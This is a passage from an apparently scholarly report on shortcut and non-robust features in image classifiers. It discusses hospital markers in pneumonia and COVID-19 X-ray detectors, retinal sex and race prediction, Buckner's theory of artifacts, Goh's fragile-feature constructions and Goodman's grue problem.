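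Habitat is therefore a real regularity, neither a grue-like predicate nor a by-product of the network. The mistake is to treat evidence of where cows are likely to be as a criterion for being a cow. This may do little harm when someone monitors the same ten camera sites to count common animals. It does more harm when the aim is to notice a species new to those sites, because the background is then treated as evidence against the right answer.

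## Medical images with hospital markings and signs doctors cannot see

Like camera traps, X-ray machines take many pictures in one place, and some hospitals see far more of a disease than others. A network can therefore predict the disease from traces the hospital leaves in its images. But networks have also predicted facts about patients from patterns in medical images that specialists had never noticed.

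Most of these studies report the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen image with a condition a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program has an AUC of 1.

### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new patients from both places and on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training images. Based on radiologists' reports, 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, but only about 1 per cent of those from NIH and Indiana were.

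A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. If each X-ray with pneumonia is paired with each one without, the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH in roughly three quarters of the pairs. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. When each hospital was tested separately, the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

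The network scored slightly higher in Indiana than at either training hospital, so it did not clearly get worse at recognising pneumonia there. The combined test had overestimated its ability from the start.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5 per cent of the patients had pneumonia, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

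| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the two hospitals together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on new patients from the same hospitals, but none of this gain carried over to Indiana. It is less certain whether the imbalance made the networks worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

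Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network could also identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per X-ray were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

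Even images from a single hospital can contain such clues. A network distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

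These results rule out ordinary overfitting, since every test used new images. They do not show how much the token, the scanner or the image processing contributed to the pneumonia predictions. The labels also differed between hospitals, because Mount Sinai's counted an X-ray as a pneumonia case even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

### Tracing COVID-19 predictions to markers

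Early in the pandemic, several groups trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The detector's 408 COVID-19 images came from scientific publications and websites, and its 112,120 other images came from NIH. Every systematic difference between the two sources matched the label perfectly, whereas Waterbirds contained some exceptions to the background rule.

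The detector did well on held-back images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A detector trained on the Spanish images also did worse on images from the first detector's sources, even though its own positive and negative images came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues checked several other explanations for the drop in performance on outside images. Simpler models did no better on those images. The drop also remained when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They tested this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the published X-rays might have shown more obvious disease.

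They then looked for the features responsible. *Saliency maps*, which estimate how much each pixel affects a prediction, highlighted the lungs but also the left and right markers, arrows and the edges of the images. They also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look like positive ones, and vice versa. It changed how cloudy the lungs looked, a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

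Both methods only suggest what the detector might be using, so the researchers also edited some images. They swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. For the negative image, the detector's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. For the positive image, the odds fell by a factor of about 280. When the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, at most four had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

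The swap is the best evidence here because it changed the marker but not the lungs. With so few edited images, though, it can't show how much of the lost performance was due to markers.

Testing at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that in X-rays from new hospitals, networks could still identify a patient's sex and whether the beam had entered from the front or the back. If either was correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a detector could use it and still pass the test at the new hospital. They concluded, without measuring the share directly, that only a minority of their detector's performance came from signs of disease. This is plausible, since the detector had already lost half its performance and also used patient position, which differed between positive and negative images in both collections.

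*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examines two subtler clues, differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It reports both in COVIDx, an open collection made by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, such as markers.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) warns that the problem is not limited to COVID-19 and that adding data does not necessarily help. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* (2026), a review on kidney tumours, reports that models often perform worse at a new hospital. One model it describes did worse on images from other manufacturers' scanners than on images from GE scanners.

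### Sex in photographs of the retina

A photograph of the retina, at the back of the eye, shows blood vessels, the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fovea (the centre of sharp vision). Eye doctors knew of no way to tell a patient's sex from one. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, and the networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97.

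They got this result in two different groups of new patients. One came from UK Biobank, a British health study whose participants were mostly white. The other came from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, whose patients were mostly Hispanic and whose clinics used several makes of camera. The researchers scored the groups separately, so a difference between the sources could not have raised the result, as it did for pneumonia. But both sources had supplied training images, so neither group tested the model on images from a new source.

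*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) reports a test of a network trained on 84,743 UK Biobank photographs. The network identified sex correctly in 86.5 per cent of new Biobank photographs and in 78.6 per cent of 252 photographs from a specialist eye centre that had supplied no training images. At the eye centre, its accuracy was 69.4 per cent when the fovea was diseased and 85.4 per cent in healthy eyes. The test was small, but the lower accuracy in diseased eyes is what we would expect if the network used a real anatomical difference that disease can obscure. It would be harder to explain if the network had relied on a marking left by the camera.

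To locate the signal, Poplin and colleagues showed three eye doctors 100 heat maps for the sex prediction without telling them what the maps were meant to explain. The doctors agreed that 78 highlighted the optic disc and 71 the blood vessels. These maps came from smaller networks than the main results did, and they show which regions of an image influenced the prediction but not which features within those regions mattered. *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment from Retinal Fundus Images Using a CSP-ConvNext Model* (2026) still describes saliency maps as insufficient for clinical decisions.

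### Teaching people the retinal differences

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) looked for differences between male and female eyes that people could measure. They built a network using 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, then altered photographs so that the network would classify them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper.

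The researchers turned these impressions into 14 hypotheses and tested them on 100 new photographs. Nine held up, so they tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five held up again. The male eyes had

- a greater total length of blood vessels;
- more branches;
- more branching points;
- more of the upper outer quarter of the retina covered by vessels;
- a darker area around the optic disc.

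The second test showed that the first had exaggerated some differences. In the first 100 photographs, male eyes had clearly larger optic discs (*d* = 0.71), but in the next 400, the difference was small and no longer statistically significant (*d* = 0.12).

The five confirmed differences are also small. Male eyes averaged 349 branching points and female eyes 333, with a standard deviation of over 50 within each sex. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone who saw one eye of each sex and guessed that the one with more branching points was male would be right about 58 per cent of the time.

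Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 eye doctors and 31 people with no medical experience of such images. Participants saw pairs of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and had to pick the man's. The doctors were right 51.6 per cent of the time and the others 52.0 per cent, no better than chance. After about 15 minutes of training, which included an explanation of the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, the doctors scored 65.9 per cent and the others 66.2 per cent, so the doctors' experience of examining retinas gave them no advantage.

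People's scores at choosing the male eye from a pair are roughly comparable with the networks' AUCs, because the AUC measures performance on the same task. People scored about 0.66. The network that had inspired the hypotheses scored 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another, and the network from Poplin and colleagues' much larger study scored 0.97. If the five differences were independent and followed bell curves, even the best combination of them would be right only about 65 per cent of the time, so most of what the best networks detect has not been described.

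The researchers excluded diseased eyes, and the men and women in the two sets of photographs used to test the hypotheses were of similar age, so neither disease nor age is likely to explain the five differences. They had no data on ethnicity. The 400 photographs came from the same hospital as some of the training images, so the study doesn't show that these differences hold elsewhere. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the explanation, because no group practised with feedback alone.

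### Recorded race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally believed that nobody could identify it from an X-ray.

The researchers trained on one of three large American collections of chest X-rays and tested on the other two. The AUC in these tests was between 0.91 and 0.98 for Asian, Black and white patients. With three-dimensional chest scans, the AUC fell from 0.96 on the original collection to 0.87 and 0.90 on two others, still far above chance.

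Gichoya and colleagues then tested several possible explanations. The table gives results for identifying Black patients in one or more of the chest X-ray collections.

| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index (weight relative to height) | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, mainly bone, cut to a uniform level | 0.94–0.96 |
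| X-rays from patients with no disease found | 0.95 |
| Ordinary X-rays | 0.94–0.99 |

None of the suspected differences came close to explaining the result. The researchers also filtered the images as Yin and colleagues had filtered ordinary photographs. Networks still did well when only fine detail remained, even when the team's radiologists could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. Networks also did well on heavily blurred images, and they usually did almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole.

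A scanner trace, like the one Zech and colleagues found for hospitals, could produce a signal spread this widely, but it is an unlikely explanation. It would have to be linked to race in the same way at several hospitals. In two of the three collections, all patients had their X-rays taken in the same places by the same procedures, and the networks still did well when the researchers used images from a single type of equipment.

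Other explanations are harder to exclude. The researchers could not check whether some bone remained visible after they removed the brightest areas. When they trained a network on data with diseases equally distributed across the groups, its AUC was only 0.75. This may be because the training set was smaller, or because disease matters more than the other tests suggest. Nobody has identified the features that carry the signal.

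Results from other kinds of data are mixed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well, and seemed to depend on other known differences between the patient groups. In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

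### Demographic information at new hospitals

A network trained only to detect disease may also pick up a patient's age, sex or race, and could use this information as a shortcut. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether this causes problems at new hospitals. They trained thousands of networks on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier to predict demographic information from the network's internal values. The better this classifier did, the more demographic information the network had encoded.

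For each network, they also measured how much more often it missed disease in one group than in another. This gap reached 30 percentage points between age groups. In five combinations of task and demographic group for which they give figures, networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps (correlations of 0.59 to 0.82).

The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks that were more accurate overall in Boston also tended to be more accurate elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and demographic group, the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. One network trained on X-rays from Stanford treated men and women almost equally there, but in Boston the share of ill patients it labelled healthy rose by 3.9 percentage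 points for women and only 0.8 for men.

If a developer has no data from the new hospital, the best choice may be the network that encodes the least demographic information. Among networks with acceptable accuracy, this rule gave smaller average gaps at new hospitals than choosing the network that was fairest in Boston. The evidence links demographic information to unequal errors at new hospitals, not to lower overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues note that a network can encode such information without using it, and that sex, for example, can be a real cause of disease.

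### Unnoticed signs and signs that fail elsewhere

Whether doctors can see a feature is not enough to decide whether to trust it. The medical cases include features that specialists have noticed and features they haven't, and in both groups some work at another hospital and some don't.

| | Specialists knew about it | Specialists had not noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely to work at other hospitals** | Cloudy lungs in COVID-19; chest tubes in patients with a collapsed lung | Differences between male and female retinas; the pattern linked to race in chest X-rays |
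| **Likely to fail at other hospitals** | Metal tokens, arrows and printed markers | Traces of the hospital spread throughout an X-ray |

Anyone can see a metal token, but its link with pneumonia depends on which patients a particular hospital treats. Doctors had long looked at retinal photographs without noticing the differences between the sexes, yet a network could use these differences in healthy eyes at a hospital it had not trained on. Some of the differences were visible. Doctors could see the blood vessels but did not use them to judge sex, and they learned to do so in 15 minutes. The doctors' training did not change the retinas, so it could not have made the signs more reliable.

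Chest tubes, which Zech and colleagues mention, show that a feature can work at many hospitals and still be the wrong one to use. Doctors insert a tube to treat a collapsed lung, so a network can find many cases by looking for tubes. This would work wherever doctors use the same treatment, but the network might miss new patients who have no tube yet and most need the diagnosis.

Whether a feature will work elsewhere depends mainly on what connects it with the label. A token is connected with pneumonia through a hospital's habits and mix of patients, which can differ in another city. Blood vessels are part of the patient's body, so their connection with sex is less likely to change between hospitals. Nobody knows what connects the X-ray pattern with reported race, so its success in three American collections is weaker evidence that it would work in a country where people use different racial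 categories.

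## Artifact, grue-like feature or real pattern

Nobody knows what connects most non-robust features with the labels they predict. Critics have dismissed them as random noise that networks fitted by accident, while defenders have taken them for real patterns in the world. In 2020, Buckner argued that there are other options, because a pattern can predict something reliably even if an instrument or method partly produced it.

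### Artifacts that carry information

Buckner calls such patterns *artifacts*. Unlike noise, they are systematic and reproducible, but they arise from an interaction between an instrument or processing method and the world. A lens flare in a photograph shows roughly where the light source was, but the flare's appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light. Flares seldom mislead anyone, because people know what causes them.

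Someone who does not know an artifact's origin can easily misread it. Suppose a train travelling at 30 metres a second sounds its horn at a steady 400 hertz. A person beside the track hears about 439 hertz as the train approaches and 368 hertz as it moves away. A listener who did not know about the Doppler effect might conclude that the horn had changed its note, but one who understood it could calculate the train's speed from the two pitches.

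Another of Buckner's examples is closer to what a network does. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the sum overshoots next to each jump, an effect called the Gibbs phenomenon. Increasing the number of waves from five to 125 moves the peak from a twentieth of a cycle from the jump to a five-hundredth, but its height stays at about 1.18.

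The peak reliably shows where the signal jumps, but it is a poor measure of the signal's value. Buckner imagines someone using a Fourier series to analyse the electrical signal from a heart. The overshoot might help to separate the phases of a heartbeat, but using its height to calibrate a pacemaker could be a serious mistake.

A deep network also transforms its input many times before it produces a label. Buckner thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the last layers contain artifacts of this useful but misleading kind.

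### Patterns open only to other perceivers

Dismissing every feature that people cannot recognise would also be hasty. Many animals, including birds, have four kinds of colour receptor, where most people have three. A bird's plumage can therefore look dull to us but strikingly patterned to another bird, which may use the pattern to choose a mate. Buckner counts these extra colours as real features of the plumage.

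The fact that people cannot see a pattern doesn't show whether it is an artifact. We can settle whether the plumage pattern is real by measuring reflected light with instruments, without relying on birds' eyes. For the patterns that image classifiers use, the nearest equivalents are fixed filters, like the one Yin and colleagues used, and other networks, though these may share the classifiers' artifacts.

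The preprint proposes intervention as a further test. While living in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through one particular forest in sunshine, probably because of the flickering light. A jagged, shimmering shape would spread across his field of view. This shimmer predicted the forest perfectly, but removing it with a drug would not have changed the forest. By contrast, suppose a network predicts how proteins fold from a complicated pattern spread along the whole molecule. If biologists could alter that pattern to produce a fold they had chosen, this would be strong evidence that the pattern was not a mere artifact.

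Passing this test is good evidence that a pattern is real, but failing it is much weaker evidence that it isn't. A rash is a real sign of measles, even though covering it doesn't cure the disease. Many features in this report, such as cloudy lungs on an X-ray, are signs in the same sense. Buckner accepts that requiring a pattern to have causal power might be too strict. For signs, changing the instrument and leaving the object alone is more informative, because an artifact such as lens flare disappears with a different lens, while the sun stays in the image.

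### Finding out where a pattern comes from

Buckner's main proposal is that researchers develop a theory of the artifacts that deep networks produce, beginning with a taxonomy. Buckner first separates features that predict reliably from those that do not, then divides the predictive ones into those people can recognise and those they cannot, and finally divides the unrecognisable ones into artifacts and patterns inherent in the data.

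Researchers would also look for the conditions that produce each type. They have already done this for image-generating networks, whose early versions left a faint checkerboard pattern in their images. The pattern came from an interaction between the data and the size of the steps in which the network built up an image. Knowing this, researchers could predict the checkerboard and reduce it by changing the method.

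The remaining strategy is *triangulation*, which Buckner takes from sociology. Sociologists often have no fully trustworthy method, so they ask the same question in several ways and put more trust in an answer that keeps coming up. Similarly, a researcher could train many kinds of network on the same data and see which features appear in all of them. But Buckner notes that researchers can't know what to vary without knowing which design choices produce which artifacts, so the strategies depend on one another.

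The taxonomy has a gap because it includes artifacts only among the features that people cannot recognise, so it would miss the metal tokens on hospital X-rays. Seeing a feature makes its origin easier to trace but does not establish it, so the question about origin should apply to every predictive feature.

Buckner also treats "robust" and "recognisable to people" as the same thing, although the formal definition of robustness does not mention people. Some very odd features meet that definition.

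### Two ways to build a fragile feature

The taxonomy's first entries come from Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, which constructs fragile features out of simpler ones. Goh considers only linear features, which are weighted sums of the numbers in an image. Let *x* be the list of those numbers, shifted so that each averages zero, and let *a* be the list of weights. The feature is

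*f*(*x*) = *a*ᵀ*x* / ‖*a*‖_Σ

where ‖*a*‖_Σ is the standard deviation of *a*ᵀ*x* over the data, so that *f* has a variance of 1.

Now an attacker adds a change δ of size at most ε. Because *f* is linear, *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(δ), so the damage does not depend on the image. The attacker can push in either direction, so it does not depend on the label *y* either. The lowest value that *a*ᵀδ can reach is −ε‖*a*‖\*, where ‖*a*‖\* is the "dual norm" of the weights. If the attacker's limit is a Euclidean distance, this is just the ordinary length of *a*. The feature's robust usefulness, meaning its average correlation with the label under the worst attack, is therefore

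E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] − ε‖*a*‖\* / ‖*a*‖_Σ

The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is what the attack takes away.

Goh's first construction, which Buckner calls an *ensemble*, adds up many weak features. Suppose an image contains 100 uncorrelated measurements, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.07 with the label. One measurement alone is almost useless. Their sum has a correlation of 0.7, because its usefulness grows with the square root of the number of measurements. If ε is 0.05, an attack lowers the correlation by 5 for both a single measurement and the sum, which leaves the sum's correlation at −4.3.

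An ensemble is thus useful but fragile. Buckner describes it as robust, but Goh calls it non-robust, which is consistent with the formula. This mistake doesn't affect Buckner's suggestion that a mature science might want to keep ensembles, because that suggestion depends on their being predictive. Buckner compares them to textures we would name if we could recognise them.

The second construction, a *containment*, mixes a good feature with a useless one. Let *x*₁ have variance 1 and correlation 0.8 with the label. Let *x*₂ have variance 0.0001 and no correlation with the label or *x*₁. Keeping ε at 0.05, we compare *x*₁ with the mixture *x*₁ + 50*x*₂.

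| Feature | Length of the weights | Standard deviation before rescaling | Usefulness | Loss under attack | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| *x*₁ + 50*x*₂ | 50.01 | 1.118 | 0.72 | 2.24 | −1.52 |

In ordinary images, the second part of the mixture varies only half as much as the first, so the mixture still predicts the label quite well. But the attacker can move *x*₂ by 0.05, five times its standard deviation, which shifts the mixture by 2.5 before rescaling. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though only its robust first part helps predict the label and the attack works by changing the useless second part. Goh calls this a flaw in the definition and says that finding a definition that separates the two constructions remains an open problem.

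Such mixtures need not be deliberate, since superposition can produce readings of much the same kind.

Still, containments cannot be the main reason networks learned from the permuted set. The best attack on the mixture moves *x*₂ by almost 0.05 and *x*₁ by only 0.001, so it would leave the useful part attached to the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their experiments show something more precise than their definition captures.

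### Twins that agree on all the data

Buckner says that containments are gerrymandered in the way that "grue" is, but the comparison is only partly right. Before *t*, no observation can favour "green" over "grue", whereas ordinary data do favour *x*₁ over the mixture, because *x*₁ has a correlation of 0.80 with the label and the mixture has a correlation of 0.72.

Nakkiran pointed out a much closer parallel. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that has the same value on all the data. In the task with black and white squares, for example, noise moves each pixel value by at most 0.1 from −1 or 1. One robust feature is 1 for white squares and −1 for black ones. Its non-robust counterpart has the same value when every pixel value is within the range the noise can produce, and the opposite value otherwise.

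The two features agree on every square that the source can produce, so no amount of further data from it could distinguish them. But each image has 3,072 values, and at least one nearly always lies within 0.001 of the edge of its range, so a tiny change is enough to reverse the twin's output. The twin has the structure of "grue", with "within the range of the noise" in place of "examined before *t*".

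Nakkiran concluded that the definition is "vacuous", because every set of data has non-robust features under it, and that which features qualify depends on which functions count as features. If only linear functions count, this twin disappears, although containments remain. Someone then has to justify the choice of functions, just as Goodman's reasoner has to justify a vocabulary. In practice, the network's architecture and training determine the choice, strongly favouring some functions over others. That explains why networks seldom learn arbitrary twins, but it doesn't guarantee that the favoured functions suit the world.

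The permuted labels rule out containments more clearly than they rule out twins. An attack on the twin pushes a white square just out of range, and the new label, "black", matches the twin's answer. A second network trained on such images would classify ordinary squares correctly if it learned the twin, but it is far more likely to learn the simpler rule that white squares are "black", which fits the images just as well. However, the geometric explanation of the permuted result involves something similar for photographs, a decision boundary that passes very close to the real images.

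### Whether being an artifact depends on our purposes

Engineers often use "artifact" to mean an unwanted by-product. On that definition, whether something is an artifact depends on what somebody wants. Buckner mentions J. J. Abrams, who deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares. Those flares would not be artifacts in this sense, because Abrams wanted them.

It is better to define artifacts by their origin and decide separately whether to use them. The Gibbs overshoot is then an artifact for both the person timing heartbeats and the person setting a pacemaker, although its usefulness to them differs.

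Defining artifacts by origin raises a different problem, because colours also depend on an interaction between the world and an observer. Buckner's example is a photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold, depending on how their visual systems accounted for the lighting. If every pattern that depends on an observer is an artifact, then green is an artifact, just as a lens flare is.

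The difference between an artifact and a real pattern is probably one of degree. Emeralds and grass look alike to people under many kinds of light, and instruments that work nothing like an eye show that both reflect similar wavelengths. A lens flare disappears when the photographer changes the lens. The more ways there are to observe a pattern, the less reason there is to attribute it to any one of them.

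### How much agreement between networks is worth

Triangulation relies on the same reasoning, and it gives stronger evidence when the methods differ more. Suppose each of five networks has a 90 per cent chance of responding to a real pattern and a 30 per cent chance of responding to an artifact, and all five respond. If their responses are independent, this result is 243 times as likely for a real pattern as for an artifact. If the networks share an architecture, so that an artifact shows up in all five or in none, the result is only about twice as likely for a real pattern.

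Most of the evidence from transfer is closer to the second situation, because the networks were mostly trained in similar ways.

Networks that differ in every other respect can still be trained on the same data, so their agreement on a feature does not rule out an artifact. If two hospitals mark their X-rays differently, any competent learner may pick up the marks, and agreement among a hundred architectures would only confirm that the marks are there. To detect an artifact of the camera or the collection, researchers need to vary the camera or the collection. Even this would not reveal a grue-like feature that agrees with a better one in all the sources they can sample.

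### Whether a theory of artifacts is possible

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, apply Buckner's proposal to medicine. They call a mistake *strange* if it would strike people as radically wrong and comes from a change in the data that they either don't notice or consider irrelevant. For example, a system might diagnose meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour because of an inscrutable pattern in the input. They argue that nobody can anticipate the nature or size of such errors until someone develops a theory of artifacts.

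They also consider the philosopher Paul Humphreys's proposal to allow only models whose answers never stray too far from the truth, as measured by human judgments of similarity. They object that nobody could be certain a model met this condition, because any test covers a limited sample. That is correct, but a theory of artifacts would also rest on limited samples, so it could make strange errors easier to predict without ruling them out.

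*The strangest error*, a post on a blog hosted by HLRS, a supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, rejects the whole project. It argues that a theory of artifacts should predict which artifacts a system will produce without anyone running the system. But according to the post, only the trained model picks out exactly those patterns, and there is no reason why any other method should pick out the same ones. A theory that did so would amount to a justified general principle of induction. If Goodman's riddle has no solution, there is no such principle, so there can be no such theory.

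This sets the standard too high. Optical engineers can predict lens flares from the design of a lens without first solving the riddle of induction. The work on checkerboards provides a small theory of the same kind. Stevinson and colleagues went a little further by using the overlaps between class directions to predict the side effects of attacks, but their predictions were accurate only for networks with very few dimensions.

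The objection conflates whether a pattern comes from a network's processing with whether the pattern will continue to hold in all new cases. Researchers can investigate the first question by changing the existing network. The answer helps with the second question, which Goodman made difficult, but cannot settle it. Anyone applying a theory of artifacts would also have to project predicates such as "convolutional" from networks people have studied to those they have not, taking for granted that those predicates can be projected.

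Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning, as a formal method of induction, always needs conceptual or theoretical resources to get started. If so, a theory of artifacts, like any other science, adds to the assumptions that researchers already make and lets them check some of these. It would not have to supply an induction that rests on no assumptions.

### Opportunity or problem

In *Comparative Bias in the Science of Machine Behaviour*, Buckner (2021) suggested that networks' answers to adversarial examples may sometimes be correct, and that critics compare networks with an exaggerated picture of human reasoning. If a feature predicts well in natural data, Buckner finds it hard to justify excluding it from science without "a flat-footed form of anthropocentrism".

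The argument about artifacts provides the kind of justification that Buckner says is hard to find. We can distrust a feature, visible to people or not, because we don't know its origin. The same standard applies to telescopes and X-ray machines. It justifies caution until someone investigates the feature, but not permanently excluding it.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, is less hopeful about the same possibility. The title alludes to a horse that people believed could count until an investigator found that it was watching its trainer. Boge worries more about the reverse case, in which a network succeeds because of features that really do generalise but for which no human has a concept. People could then make successful predictions that they did not understand. Boge remarks that Buckner presents this more as an opportunity than as a problem.

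A study that Boge describes shows how hard such a feature might be to interpret. Researchers trained a network to predict the motion of a pendulum, and two of its internal units tracked the spring constant and the damping constant, which physicists also use. The researchers could see this easily because they already knew which quantities to plot. If the units had tracked a quantity that physicists have no name for, the researchers would not have known what to compare them with.

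Boge also doubts that networks have concepts, even alien ones, because tiny changes to an image can make them fail completely. If a police officer failed to recognise a fugitive wearing a little make-up, we would not conclude that the officer had a different concept of the fugitive. This is a reasonable doubt about what a network understands, but the features could be real even if the network has no concept of them, just as temperature is real although a thermometer has no concept of it. Boge accepts that easily disturbed features might still correspond to useful patterns.

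Buckner partly answers the worry about understanding. An explanation can be good because people find it easy to grasp, but also because it is precise, accurate, insensitive to background conditions or well connected with other theories. Scientists might accept a loss in one respect for gains in the others. But a feature of unknown origin is poorly connected with other theories, so an explanation that relies on it would usually do badly in more than one respect.

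### The seven cases compared

The table below classifies the main features in each case by their most probable source. A "grue-like" rule matches a good one on the available examples but makes arbitrary exceptions elsewhere.

| Case | Classification | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Fine patterns in relabelled photographs | Real pattern or artifact, undecided | Networks that learned them could label new photographs. The camera, the file format or the first network may have contributed. |
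| Features that transfer between networks | Undecided if they transfer, artifact if they do not | Agreement came mostly from networks trained in similar ways. Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks taught other networks nothing useful. |
| Interference between stored features | Artifact of the network | The stored features can be real, but the network detects one when another is present. The best evidence comes from small networks. |
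| Patterns in adversarial images shown to people | Real pattern if made with robust networks, otherwise undecided | People respond strongly to the first kind and little or not at all to the second, which may still be predictive. |
| Texture | Real pattern | Skin, fur and bark belong to the object, and people have long made successful predictions from them. |
| Background | Real but local pattern | Animals do live in particular habitats, but moving an animal does not change what it is. |
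| Medical images | Artifact for hospital traces, real pattern for retinal differences, undecided for recorded race | Scanners and local habits leave the traces. People measured the retinal differences independently of the network. Nobody has identified what carries the signal for race. |

None of the main features is grue-like, but some of the rules that networks built from features are. For example, networks memorised exceptions for mislabelled squares and, probably, for many of the Waterbirds pictures with unusual backgrounds. The features in these rules were ordinary, but the list of exceptions was arbitrary. "Grue" is also an arbitrary combination of ordinary parts, since its definition uses only "green", "blue" and a date.

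The category of real patterns is broad. *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds* (Valero, 2023) identifies the naturalness of a kind solely with its degree of projectibility. On this view, elephant skin would rank above grassy backgrounds, because it remains a good guide when the animal moves. The view is attractive for cases like these, where a sharp line between real and unreal would be hard to draw. But an artifact can also be highly projectible. Doppler shifts have followed the same law for as long as anyone has measured them, so ranking patterns by projectibility would not keep a listener from thinking that a passing horn had changed its note.

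A similar dispute exists over clustering algorithms, which group unlabelled data. *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (Mollema 2024) describes the philosopher David Watson as sympathetic to comparing these algorithms with human cognition but sceptical that they reveal what exists. The same caution is appropriate for the undecided rows of the table.

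Researchers could resolve some of those rows by photographing the same objects with several cameras, storing the pictures in different formats, and training different kinds of network on each set. If a fine pattern still predicted the label when both the camera and the type of network changed, it would be hard to explain as an artifact of either. If it disappeared when the file format changed, it would clearly be an artifact of the format, though it might still be useful to anyone whose pictures were all in the original format.

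## What failure under distribution shift shows about projection

A network that relies on grass to recognize cows, or on markers specific to one hospital, can do well until it is given pictures of cows off grass or images from another hospital. This might suggest that a feature that fails after such a change was never worth projecting, and that one that still predicts well was. These conclusions are easier to test in an artificial task where researchers set every correlation themselves.

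### Coloured digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then reversed a random quarter of the labels, so the shape of the digit predicts the resulting label 75 per cent of the time. They also coloured each image red or green so that colour predicts this label 80 per cent of the time in one training set and 90 per cent in another, but only 10 per cent in the test set.

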